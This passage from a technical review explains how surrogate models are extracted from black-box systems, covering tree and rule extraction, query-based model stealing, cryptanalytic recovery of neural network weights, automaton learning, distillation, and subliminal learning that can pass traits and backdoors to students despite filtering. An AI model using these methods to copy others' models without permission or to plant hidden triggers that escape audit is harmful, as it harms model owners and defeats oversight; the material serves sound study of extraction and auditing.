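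The experiments mainly compared the new method with CART, another standard tree learner, which received the original's answers on the existing training inputs. The TREPAN study lacked this comparison, in which the main difference between the methods is the new queries. The new method had higher fidelity on all 12 problems compared, usually by a small margin. Bastani and colleagues measured fidelity on most of the classification problems with the F1 score, which is 1 when the tree labels positive exactly the cases that the original does. The new method scored 0.957 to CART's 0.945 on a random forest for breast cancer, and 0.900 to 0.818 on one for prostate cancer.

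A small difference in how often trees match a controller's actions can accompany a large difference in how well they perform its task. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a workshop paper by the same researchers, Bastani, Kim and Bastani, extracted 31-node trees, counting both tests and leaves, from a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The new method's tree matched the controller's actions 86.8% of the time, and CART's tree matched them 83.8% of the time. When used to control the cart, the new method's tree scored 190 points and CART's scored 35.6, compared with 200 for the original controller.

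### The diabetes forest

The 2017 study's largest case was a random forest that predicted which patients were at high risk of type 2 diabetes. It used 384 features, mostly drawn from diagnoses and prescriptions, and the records of 578 patients. The forest was a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the real diagnoses. The new method had higher fidelity to the forest than CART and born-again trees at every tree size.

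Bastani and colleagues then tested whether people could read the result. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a 31-node tree and a much shorter rule list, both extracted from the forest, and asked five questions about each. The students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02). One question was about which rules apply to patients who take arthritis medication, and 91% answered it correctly from the tree but only 65% from the list. Readers of a list can easily lose track of which earlier rules must fail before a later one applies. The researchers also checked four of the correct answers against the forest's own behaviour. The answers from the tree matched the forest in all four cases, and those from the rule list matched in three. Students of machine learning are a favourable audience, though, and the study did not test doctors.

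The tree also revealed a problem in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk, and those with none of them as high risk. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on how to lower their risk. The records fitted this explanation, since patients in that group with no earlier visit had a significantly higher rate of diabetes than patients with one.

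The researchers confirmed that the pattern was present in both the forest and the data, so it was not an artifact of the tree. A clinic that used the forest to decide who needs preventive care might withdraw that care from the people who were benefiting from it. A ranking of features by overall influence would not have revealed the pattern, because none of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the forest's top 40. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with high risk among patients in general (0.008) but a negative correlation in this group (−0.098).

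### Rules from a forest's own trees

If the original is a forest and the builder can read it, the builder does not need to invent inputs. The forest already contains thousands of rules, one for each path from the top of a tree to a lower node, and the builder has to choose a few. Bonasera and Carrizosa do this by integer programming, an optimisation method for yes-or-no choices. Their program selects rules so that each training example falls under exactly one, keeps the number of rules below a limit, and favours stable rules with small errors.

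Bonasera and Carrizosa tested their method on 14 datasets, using forests of 500 trees and a limit of four rules. Their rules disagreed with the forest on 10.7% of cases on average. An earlier method called SIRUS did better, with 5.4%, and two others scored 9.7% and 17.9%. So a few rules can match a forest of 500 trees on about nine cases out of ten, at least when each tree is only two tests deep. A new input may fall under several of the rules or under none. If several apply, the method uses the one that covers the most training data. If none applies, it predicts the most common class. Anyone who runs the rules in place of the forest would have to decide whether that default is safe.

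*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports Vidal and Schiffer's result that any such forest can also be compiled into a single tree of minimal size that always gives the same outputs. It adds that even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest on every input is NP-hard.

### Rules for language models and clinical models

Decision trees and rules test features, which must first be defined when the input is ordinary text. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied small language models fine-tuned to classify text, for example as spam or ordinary messages, or as sarcastic or sincere remarks. Rules that checked for up to 32 particular words matched an average of 74.6% of the classifiers' decisions across five tasks. A builder could fit these rules using only the classifier's answers.

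J-Miner does better by using the classifier's internal states, so it is not a black-box method. It translates those states into words from the model's vocabulary and uses the words as variables. A variable called "worse" can be active even if the text never contains that word. With 16 variables, the rules matched 91.6% of decisions on the same five tasks and 88.8% over all six two-class tasks. A single variable matched 76.7% over the six, compared with 50 to 57% for always giving the more common answer. As with the promoters, fidelity was much lower on the classifier's mistakes, where the rules repeated its decision in only 66.2% of 281 test cases.

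To run the rules without the classifier, Gao and colleagues trained a separate network with 33 million parameters to predict the variables from the text. This network is another black box, so only the final rule can be inspected. Together, the network and rules matched the classifier on 91 to 93% of cases. The version that scored 93% was also trained on the classifier's verdicts, which improved fidelity by shifting the predicted variables towards the right verdict, but did not reproduce their original values any more accurately. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) handle text differently in *ACT*, where each test in the tree is a question in ordinary language, but they use the tree as a classifier itself, not as a copy of one.

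Queries alone can achieve more in medicine, where the inputs are already a list of measurements. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) used a language model to query 32 models that predict death or disability and to write a surrogate for each, as a formula rather than a tree. On average, these formulas explained 97.6% of the variance in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's surrogates. But they were about three times as long, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. The language model's surrogates were least faithful to neural networks, at 92.3%, although the researchers had expected tree models to be the hardest to reproduce.

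### Different trees that fit equally well

Two different four-leaf trees match the lender's decisions on every applicant. One tests the debt ratio first, and the other first tests whether income is above 98. Anyone who assumes the top test is the most important factor would draw a different conclusion from each tree. This does no harm if the tree is only used to make decisions, since both trees make the same ones. A more serious problem arises when two trees agree on the test data but not on other inputs, like the trees that test income and house value.

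Small changes in the data can also produce a different tree. Herbinger and colleagues fitted trees with linear models in their leaves to a standard type of tree ensemble 100 times, each time on fresh data from the same source. With one algorithm and one setting, the number of leaves ranged from 2 to 14. More queries make the extracted trees somewhat more consistent. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest with 2,000 samples per test, 52% of the tests in corresponding positions were identical, and with 20,000 samples the share rose to 67%. For born-again trees, the shares were 22% and 25%.

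Another remedy is to examine many good trees together. Statisticians call the set of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set, and *VAR* (2025) reports that programs can now list the whole set for decision trees. A feature that appears in every good tree is safer to rely on than one that appears in only one. *Pando* (2026) used a rougher version of this method as a baseline for finding the inputs behind a language model's decisions. Its program generates 200,000 random trees, discards any that contradict ten queried answers, and takes a vote among the rest. Because ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 patterns, many wrong trees are bound to survive. The program identified the relevant inputs well when the true rule had one level, but its F1 score fell to about 45 to 48% for rules with four levels.

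A feature's absence from one small tree is weak evidence that the original model doesn't use it. In the 2017 workshop paper, gender appeared in the trees extracted from seven of ten forests that predicted school grades. In the other three forests, gender still shifted the predicted grade by 0.11 to 0.32 points out of 20.

### Boundaries that are not parallel to the axes

An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so on a plot of income against debt ratio its boundaries are all horizontal or vertical. Suppose a different lender approves anyone whose income divided by 100 exceeds their debt ratio. The boundary is now a diagonal line, and a tree can only follow it with a staircase. If applicants are spread evenly, the best tree with L leaves disagrees with this lender on

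disagreement = 1 / (2L)

of applicants. A fidelity of 99% takes 50 leaves and 99.9% takes 500, for a rule that fits in one sentence. If the rule compares a weighted sum of three features with a threshold, halving the disagreement takes roughly four times as many leaves.

If the builder adds a suitable feature, such as income divided by 100 minus the debt ratio, a single test is enough, but the builder must know which combination matters. TREPAN's "at least m of n" tests handle some combinations, and linear models in the leaves handle others. However, Herbinger and colleagues found that even trees with linear models needed many leaves when the effect of one feature changed smoothly with the value of another. On one such problem, the average fidelity, measured as the share of variance explained, rose from 96.3% to 99.1% as the average number of leaves went from about 2 to 14. They suggest considering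 other readable models in such cases.

A tree can also test a weighted sum of all the features. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) uses such tests to convert a network into a tree that gives exactly the same outputs, provided the network is built from piecewise linear functions. The method needs access to the network's weights, so queries are not enough. The resulting trees also lose much of the usual appeal of trees, since every test may involve every feature and the number of branches can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Monke and colleagues accept that the trees may be too complex to understand, and they use them to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output.

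## How many queries an exact copy takes

Monke and colleagues can turn a network into a tree with identical outputs because they can read its weights. A builder who can only send queries can sometimes make an exact copy too, but must know something about the kind of model being copied. Without that knowledge, past answers cannot guarantee what the system will output for an untried input. The number of queries needed depends on what the builder can assume and how much each answer reveals.

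### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is the easiest case. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose a second lender applies it to the same two inputs, income and debt ratio, and returns the probability of approval:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ · income + w₂ · debt ratio + b))

Taking the log-odds of p undoes the conversion and leaves a linear equation:

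ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁ · income + w₂ · debt ratio + b

The equation has three unknowns, so three queries can settle them.

| Income | Debt ratio | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.26894 | −1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.98201 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00669 | −5 |

The first row gives b = −1. The second gives 100 · w₁ − 1 = 4, so w₁ is 0.05, and the third gives w₂ = −4. This lender offers even odds or better to anyone whose income is at least 20 plus 80 times the debt ratio. The copy agrees with the lender on every possible applicant.

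Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, state the general rule that with d inputs, d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient if the equations are independent. Here, the three applicants must not lie on one line in a plot of income against debt ratio. With only the first two rows of the table, any value of w₂ would fit. The two-class models they copied took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. They also copied a handwritten-digit recognition model that they had trained in their own account on Amazon's prediction service. This took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

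An exact copy requires precise answers. If the lender rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the same three queries would return 0.27, 0.98 and 0.01, and the copy would disagree with the lender on about 2.8% of applicants. Most of the error comes from the 0.01, because rounding a probability near 0 or 1 can change its log-odds a lot. Queries with answers nearer 0.5 would produce a more accurate copy.

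If the lender returns only "approved" or "refused", the builder has to search for the boundary between the two. Tramèr and colleagues found that the best method for this, developed earlier by Lowd and Meek, needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. The builder also cannot recover the lender's three parameters from any number of these labels, because doubling all three changes the lender's probabilities but none of its decisions.

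If the system returns only yes-or-no labels, q queries can produce at most 2^q patterns of answers and so can distinguish at most 2^q models. If the only unknown is an income threshold on a scale of 10,000 steps, the builder needs at least 14 queries, since 2^13 is 8,192. Halving the range with each query finds the threshold in 14. If the threshold can be any real number, the builder can approximate it as closely as they like but never determine it exactly.

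### Exact copies of decision trees

A tree's output jumps at its thresholds and stays constant between them, so there are no equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence scores that commercial services returned with each label. The score often differed from leaf to leaf, so it could identify the leaf that an input had reached. Their algorithm starts from a random input, varies one feature at a time and repeatedly halves the range to find where the score changes. Each new score reveals another leaf, which the algorithm then explores.

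Name tags ensure that this search doesn't miss a threshold. Every leaf covers a box-shaped region, so if two applicants differ only in income and reach the same leaf, everyone between them reaches it too. Two applicants with the same label may still have a threshold between them. At a debt ratio of 0.9, the lender from the earlier sections refuses an applicant with no income and approves one with an income of 100, so a search between the two would find the threshold at 98. But if the exception covered only incomes from 97 to 98, the lender would refuse both applicants and the builder would have no reason to search between them.

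Copying a credit-risk decision tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when the service accepted inputs with some features left blank. The method works less well when leaves share a tag. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct tags, and a copy made without leaving any features blank matched it on 86.4% of random inputs.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use a different kind of help, counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would have received a different output, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of 41". Their algorithm queries the centre of a region of inputs and requests the nearest input in the region with a different output. It then splits the region at that point and repeats this on both parts. If no such input exists, the whole region is a leaf.

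On the original loan example, with each input measured across its own range, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The centre of the whole space is an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.5, which the lender refuses. The nearest approved applicant has a debt ratio just under 0.5, so the algorithm splits there.
2. The centre of the low-debt half has an income of 50, which the lender approves. The nearest refusal is at an income of 40, which gives the next split.
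3. The centre of the high-debt half also has an income of 50, which the lender refuses. The nearest approval is just above 98, which gives the last split.
4. In each of the four regions that remain, the reply is that no applicant gets a different decision.

Seven requests produce the exact four-leaf tree, together with proof that nothing is missing.

Larger trees can cost far more. If feature i has sᵢ different thresholds, the formula that Khouna and colleagues give for the worst case simplifies to

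requests = 2 · Πᵢ (sᵢ + 1) − 1

Khouna and colleagues compare this with 2n + 1, the number of queries needed to confirm a tree that is already known, where n is the total number of thresholds. In the loan example, the two figures are 11 and 7. With ten features and three thresholds on each, they are about 2.1 million and 61. The researchers prove that with two or more features, no algorithm that keeps dividing the input space in this way can guarantee a better ratio. In their experiments, the algorithm did much better than its worst case. It needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the name-tag method, and it also produced exact copies of random forests.

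The guarantee comes from the reply that no input in a region gets a different output. An ordinary black box cannot give this reply, because it covers every input in the region. In the experiments, an optimisation program with full access to the model computed the replies. Explanations without such a guarantee can still save queries. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) used LIME's local explanations to copy trees and logistic regressions with up to 60 times fewer queries than earlier attacks, but the copies are not guaranteed to be exact.

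### Finding where a neural network bends

Many neural networks consist of layers of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore made of flat pieces, which meet in a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. A builder who can see the network's numerical outputs can find these bends and work out the weights from them.

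Take a network with a single neuron, ReLU(3x − 4y − 1). The builder finds a point z on the bend, takes a small step ε in some direction u and an equal step back, and computes

f(z + εu) + f(z − εu) − 2f(z)

The second difference, which is the sum of the outputs one step either side of a point minus twice the output at the point, is zero on a flat piece. On the bend it is 3ε for a step along x and 4ε for a step along y, so the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. A step along both at once gives ε. It would give 7ε if the weights had the same sign, so their signs must differ. The builder needs a few more queries to find out on which side of the bend the neuron is active. In a deeper network, the builder recovers the first layer this way, calculates its outputs, and treats the second layer as if it were the first.

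A 2020 attack of this kind by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov needed a manageable number of queries, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presents a version in which both the queries and the time grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. It demonstrates the method on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

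Almost all of these attacks assume that the builder knows how many layers the network has and how wide they are. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, remove that assumption by guessing each layer's width and checking for signs of a wrong guess. If the guess is too large, for example, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each nonexistent neuron. They recovered the structure of all the networks they tested. The six they list in detail took between about 280,000 and 14 million queries. The largest of these has 784 inputs and about 55,000 parameters, and the faster of their two methods copied it in 44 minutes. The copies' outputs differed from the originals' by at most about 0.00000002, so the copies are exact apart from numerical error. In tests of the slower method on three of the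 six networks, the researchers supplied the neurons' correct signs instead of recovering them. The faster method copied two of those three without this help.

These results apply to fully connected ReLU networks that return precise numbers and accept any numbers as input. When a network returns only labels, the builder can still follow the boundary between two labels, which also bends where a neuron switches. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack of this type that achieves functional equivalence in theory, and reports a few hours of computing for a network with 100,000 parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claims that labels are enough to recover all the parameters in polynomial time. It reports tests of the attack's parts on a network with about a million parameters,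 but leaves a complete black-box program to future work.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute that claim. To recover a neuron, the attack needs points where it switches, and some neurons rarely switch. They trained networks with 20 layers on images of digits and clothing, and found that the rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth. When they ran the attack's search for a million boundary points, it found neurons about in proportion to how often they switched. Missing a neuron that is always on distorts the builder's estimates of every later layer, because the neuron's output feeds into all of them.

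Their remedy recovers the effect of such a neuron from bends in the next layer. This is a sensible compromise, but the copy gives the same outputs as the original only while the neuron stays on. It is therefore no longer functionally equivalent, and it fails in the same way as the loan surrogate that leaves out the exception for high incomes.

### Learning an automaton

Some systems take sequences as input instead of a fixed list of numbers. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time and accepts or rejects it depending on the state it ends in. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns such an automaton exactly using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the box accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the box on every string. If it does not, the reply must include a counterexample, a string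 on which the two differ.

Suppose the box reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those in which the number of a's is a multiple of three, including zero. L* keeps a table with a row for each string it is tracking and a column for each ending it has tried. It treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds an ending that, when added to both, makes the box accept one and reject the other.

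The table starts with one column, for the empty ending. The box accepts the empty string and b, and rejects a, so a must lead to a second state. L* then queries aa and ab. The box rejects both, so L* provisionally assigns them to the same state as a. Every step from a known state now leads to a known state, and L* proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only strings that contain no a.

This guess is right for every string of up to two letters, but it rejects aaa, which the box accepts. It makes this mistake because it treats a and aa as the same state. Adding another a to each gives aa, which the box rejects, and aaa, which it accepts. L* therefore adds a column for the ending "a" and fills in the table.

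| String | Accepted as it stands? | Accepted with another a? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| a | no | no |
| aa | no | yes |
| b | yes | no |
| ab | no | no |
| aaa | yes | no |
| aab | no | yes |

The table now contains three different patterns, so there are three states. The row for aaa matches the row for the empty string, so a third a leads back to the start, and a b never changes the state. L* proposes this automaton, which is correct. In total, L* used membership queries on 11 different strings and two equivalence queries.

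L* is efficient in general. Each counterexample adds at least one state, and L* never proposes more states than the smallest correct automaton has, so a box with n states takes at most n equivalence queries. If the alphabet has k letters, the table needs at most (k + 1) · n² entries. Finding the right ending after each counterexample takes a few more queries.

But a black box can answer only membership queries, accepting or rejecting one string at a time, so it cannot confirm a guess about infinitely many strings. The builder has to replace the equivalence query with tests. If the builder knows that the box has at most m states, a finite number of tests is enough, because a wrong guess with g states must differ from the box on some string of at most g + m − 2 letters. For the two-state guess and a box with at most three states, the tests are the 15 strings of up to three letters, including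 aaa. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so this soon becomes impractical. If the builder doesn't know a limit on the number of states, random strings give only a statistical bound on the error.

### Recurrent networks as teachers

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) applied L* to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a list of numbers as their memory. They answered membership queries simply by running the network on the string. To answer equivalence queries, they sorted the network's internal memory states into groups, which gave them a rough automaton to compare with the one L* proposed. When the two automata disagreed on a string, the researchers ran the network to see which was right. If L*'s automaton was wrong, L* received the string as a counterexample.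 Otherwise, they made their grouping finer.

The method is therefore not black-box, and it does not guarantee an exact copy, because the two automata can match each other while both differ from the network.

The method worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. It extracted the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. In a larger experiment with 54 randomly generated languages, it recovered the language the network had been trained on within 30 seconds in 36 cases.

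Weiss and colleagues also compared their equivalence check with random tests. They trained two networks to recognise strings with balanced brackets, and gave each method 400 seconds. No finite automaton can handle every depth of nesting, so each counterexample led L* to build an automaton that handled one more level.

| | Looking inside the network | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nesting learned, first network | 8 | 2 |
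| Depth of nesting learned, second network | 8 | 3 |
| Agreement on training strings, first network | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| Agreement on training strings, second network | 99.98% | 94.19% |

Random strings rarely contain deeply nested brackets, so random testing seldom refutes a guess that handles only shallow nesting. Inspecting the first network's internals also revealed an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although it had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings.

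Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net", while the random tester found no mistakes in 400 seconds. But L* never produced a good automaton for this network. Its last complete guess had 134 states and was almost useless even on the training strings. An exact copy has to reproduce every quirk of the original, so a network that has nearly learned a simple rule can be much harder to copy than the rule itself. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent this one.

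### One secret input

For some black boxes, every method that relies on queries alone fails. Suppose a box accepts any 40-bit string and answers "refuse", except that it may answer "approve" on one secret string. There are N = 2^40 possible strings, or about 1.1 trillion.

The builder cannot guarantee an exact copy without trying all N strings. Suppose the builder has tried fewer than N strings and the box has rejected every one. A box with no secret would have given the same answers as a box whose secret is one of the untried strings. The builder would therefore produce the same surrogate for both boxes, and it would be wrong for at least one of them.

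Clever choices do not help. Until the builder hits the secret, every answer is "refuse", which rules out one string and gives no hint about the others. If every string is equally likely to be the secret, the chance that q different queries find it is

P(found) = q / N

A billion distinct queries cover 10⁹ / 2^40, or about 0.09%, of all possible 40-bit inputs. At 1,000 queries a second, they would take about twelve days, and the full set would take about 35 years. Each additional input bit doubles the time needed for the full set.

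The limit also applies to L*. A box with a 40-bit secret is an automaton with only 42 states, so L* needs at most a few thousand table entries. But its first hypothesis is an automaton that rejects everything, and the only counterexample is the secret, so L* relies on the equivalence query to find it.

A surrogate that misses the secret still matches the box on all but one of 1.1 trillion inputs. This may be a serious failure for an auditor, because anyone who knows the secret can use it at will. It may not matter to someone who wants to replace the box, since removing the box also removes the secret behaviour.

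The limit also does not contradict the successful attacks on ReLU networks, because those attacks rely on entering any number. Suppose a single neuron checks for the secret. It adds the inputs where the secret has a 1, subtracts those where it has a 0, and subtracts one less than the number of 1s in the secret. On strings of 0s and 1s, only the secret makes the result positive. But a builder who can enter any number can put 1,000 in one position and 0 in all the others. The output is then positive exactly when the secret has a 1 in that position, so forty such queries, one per position, reveal the whole secret.

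If the box accepts only bits, this trick fails and the chance of success falls back to q / N. The box's designer can get much the same effect by adding neurons that clip every input to between 0 and 1. The guarding neuron then stays off unless all 40 clipped inputs are close to the secret's bits. This neuron doesn't affect the output for ordinary inputs, but it does for the secret. It is therefore an exception to the view of Ito and colleagues, who call a neuron that almost never switches on "dead" and treat it as harmless because it has no effect on the output.

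The limit applies to queries, and someone who obtains the box's code may be able to do better. Barak and colleagues proved that no method of scrambling code can ensure, for every program, that the code reveals nothing beyond the outputs. Their proof uses a pair of programs. The first returns a password when it receives a secret key, and zero otherwise. The second takes a program as input, runs it on the same key, and returns 1 if the password comes out. Someone who can only make queries is unlikely to find the key, so the first program looks like one that always returns zero. Anyone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can run the second on the first and see from the resulting 1 that the first doesn't always return zero.

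The proof does not rule out hiding a secret in the code of particular programs. A box can store a one-way hash of its secret string, as login systems do with passwords, and compare it with the hash of each input. Reading the code then reveals that a secret exists but not what it is. The reader still has to try candidates one by one, but can do so on their own computer without querying the box. At a billion candidates a second, trying every 40-bit string takes about 18 minutes, while trying every 128-bit string would take far longer than the age of the universe.

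## Copying a large model by training on its answers

The networks that researchers have copied exactly are tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of parameters. Anyone copying a large language model has to settle for an approximation, so they collect its answers to many queries and train another neural network to answer in the same way. This is called distillation. The original model is called the teacher, and the new one is called the student.

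A student model is often smaller than its teacher and needs less compute to run, but it is no easier to interpret. If a student learned the lender's exception for incomes above 98, the exception would be spread over the same weights as everything else it learned, so nobody could delete it the way they could delete a line from a rule list.

### What the student learns from

For each possible answer j, the teacher computes a score zⱼ and converts the scores into probabilities:

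pⱼ = e^(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/τ)

The number τ, called the temperature, is normally 1. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the standard loss, which training adjusts the student's weights to reduce:

loss = −τ² · Σⱼ pⱼ(teacher) · ln pⱼ(student)

For a given teacher, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Builders often add a term that rewards the student for matching the true labels, but Stanton and colleagues left it out of their main experiments to study copying alone.

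For one applicant, a lender's system might give probabilities of 0.90 for approval, 0.09 for referral to a loan officer and 0.01 for refusal. One student model returns the same probabilities, while another swaps those for referral and refusal. If the builder knows only that the system's answer was "approve", both students have a loss of 0.105, so training does not favour either. With the full probabilities, the losses are 0.358 and 0.533, so training corrects the second student. Raising the temperature to 4 changes the probabilities from the lender's system to 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17, which gives the less likely answers more influence.

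A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes probabilities over its whole vocabulary. The small Pythia models compute 50,304 probabilities per token, but the finished text shows only which token the model picked. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained some students on text written by a teacher and others on the teacher's probabilities. The students given probabilities picked up one of the teacher's preferences in fewer training steps. These students also trained on text they wrote themselves, with the teacher scoring each next token, so the probabilities may not account for the whole difference.

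### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues began with an easy case. They trained a small "teacher" network to recognise handwritten digits from only 200 images, then trained a "student" network with the same architecture on the teacher's answers. With enough of these answers, the student chose the same digit as the teacher on over 99% of test images.

The result was much worse for larger networks that sorted photographs into 100 classes. A student with the same design as its teacher matched it on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. When the teacher was a combination of five networks, the researchers tried many ways of varying the training images, and the best gave 86% agreement. That figure overstates how well the student copied its teacher, because much of the agreement came from both models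 getting the same images right. Students trained to copy a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as much.

Capacity cannot explain the failure, since the identical student could have held the teacher's exact weights. A shortage of answers explains only part of it, because the student also failed to match the teacher on the images used to train it. In a simpler experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student part of the way towards the teacher:

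starting weights = λ · teacher's weights + (1 − λ) · random weights

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student still disagreed with the teacher on many images after training. At 0.375, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A perfect copy therefore existed, but training could not reach it from a distant starting point. An outsider who can only send queries doesn't have the teacher's weights, so they cannot start training near them.

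Some of the identical students were more accurate than their teachers, which would have been impossible if they had copied them perfectly.

Later measurements agree that copies remain imperfect. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, a 2025 study of how the amount of data affects the method, found that students identical to their teachers always fell short of 100% agreement, although those that agreed more tended to gain more accuracy. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) measured 30 pairs of networks that classify sprays of particles from colliders. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

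divergence = Σⱼ pⱼ(teacher) · ln( pⱼ(teacher) / pⱼ(student) )

For the student that confused referral with refusal, the divergence is 0.176, the difference between the two losses above. Distillation reduced the divergence in all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. But a student with 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it, so size does matter at that extreme. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) had reached the same conclusion from small students that failed to mimic the largest teachers.

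Fidelity is harder to measure when the teacher's answers vary at random, as a language model's usually do. Suppose a model approves the same applicant 70% of the time and refuses otherwise. Two of its answers will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so a student shouldn't be expected to match every recorded answer. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore divides the student's agreement with the teacher by the teacher's agreement with itself, after weighting rare and common actions equally. Without the weighting, a student that always approved this applicant would score 70/58, or about 1.2, despite never reproducing the refusals, so a score of 1 or more doesn't prove that the copy is perfect.

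### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait its builder never meant to copy. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pass on a preference through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, and collect its responses to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They train a student on those responses and then ask it about the trait. In the version used in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student trains on 10,000 responses, filtered to remove visible references to the trait, and then answers 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is.

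Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each weight affects the output. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η · JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this step and Δ is

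η · Δᵀ JᵀJΔ = η · |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up a given trait, and the approximation fails if the student's weights are far from the teacher's. Stanton and colleagues found that starting the student from the teacher's original, untrained weights did not improve agreement, probably because training had moved the teacher far from those weights.

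*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise treats shared starting weights as necessary. Tang and colleagues found that the effect can occur without them, but is much weaker. They gave small models a preference for an animal, trained students on the models' number sequences, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models. The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points.

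| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The researchers tried many training settings, so these figures show that the effect is possible between different models but do not show how large it would be in ordinary use.

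Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers mattered. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect. Tang and colleagues instead replaced each number with a random one, drawing each number as often as the teacher had used it. Three Pythia models kept 40 to 92% of the effect, while four OLMo models kept only 5 to 36%. This suggests that in some models, much of the signal lies in how often the teacher uses each number.

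Filtering out visible references to a trait is therefore not enough to keep a student from learning it. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers have passed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs, in the same way. A surrogate normally does not reproduce such hidden behaviours, but a student built from the same base model as its teacher may. A decision tree trained on the same number sequences could learn their frequencies, but it has no outputs that could express a preference for cats.

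### The 2026 disputes over copying

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these attributions largely on its own records, so readers mostly cannot check the totals.

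According to Anthropic, the companies behind the 16 million exchanges with Claude wanted particular skills, such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. In the terms used for model extraction, they wanted accuracy (doing the tasks well) more than fidelity (matching Claude's answers, including its mistakes).

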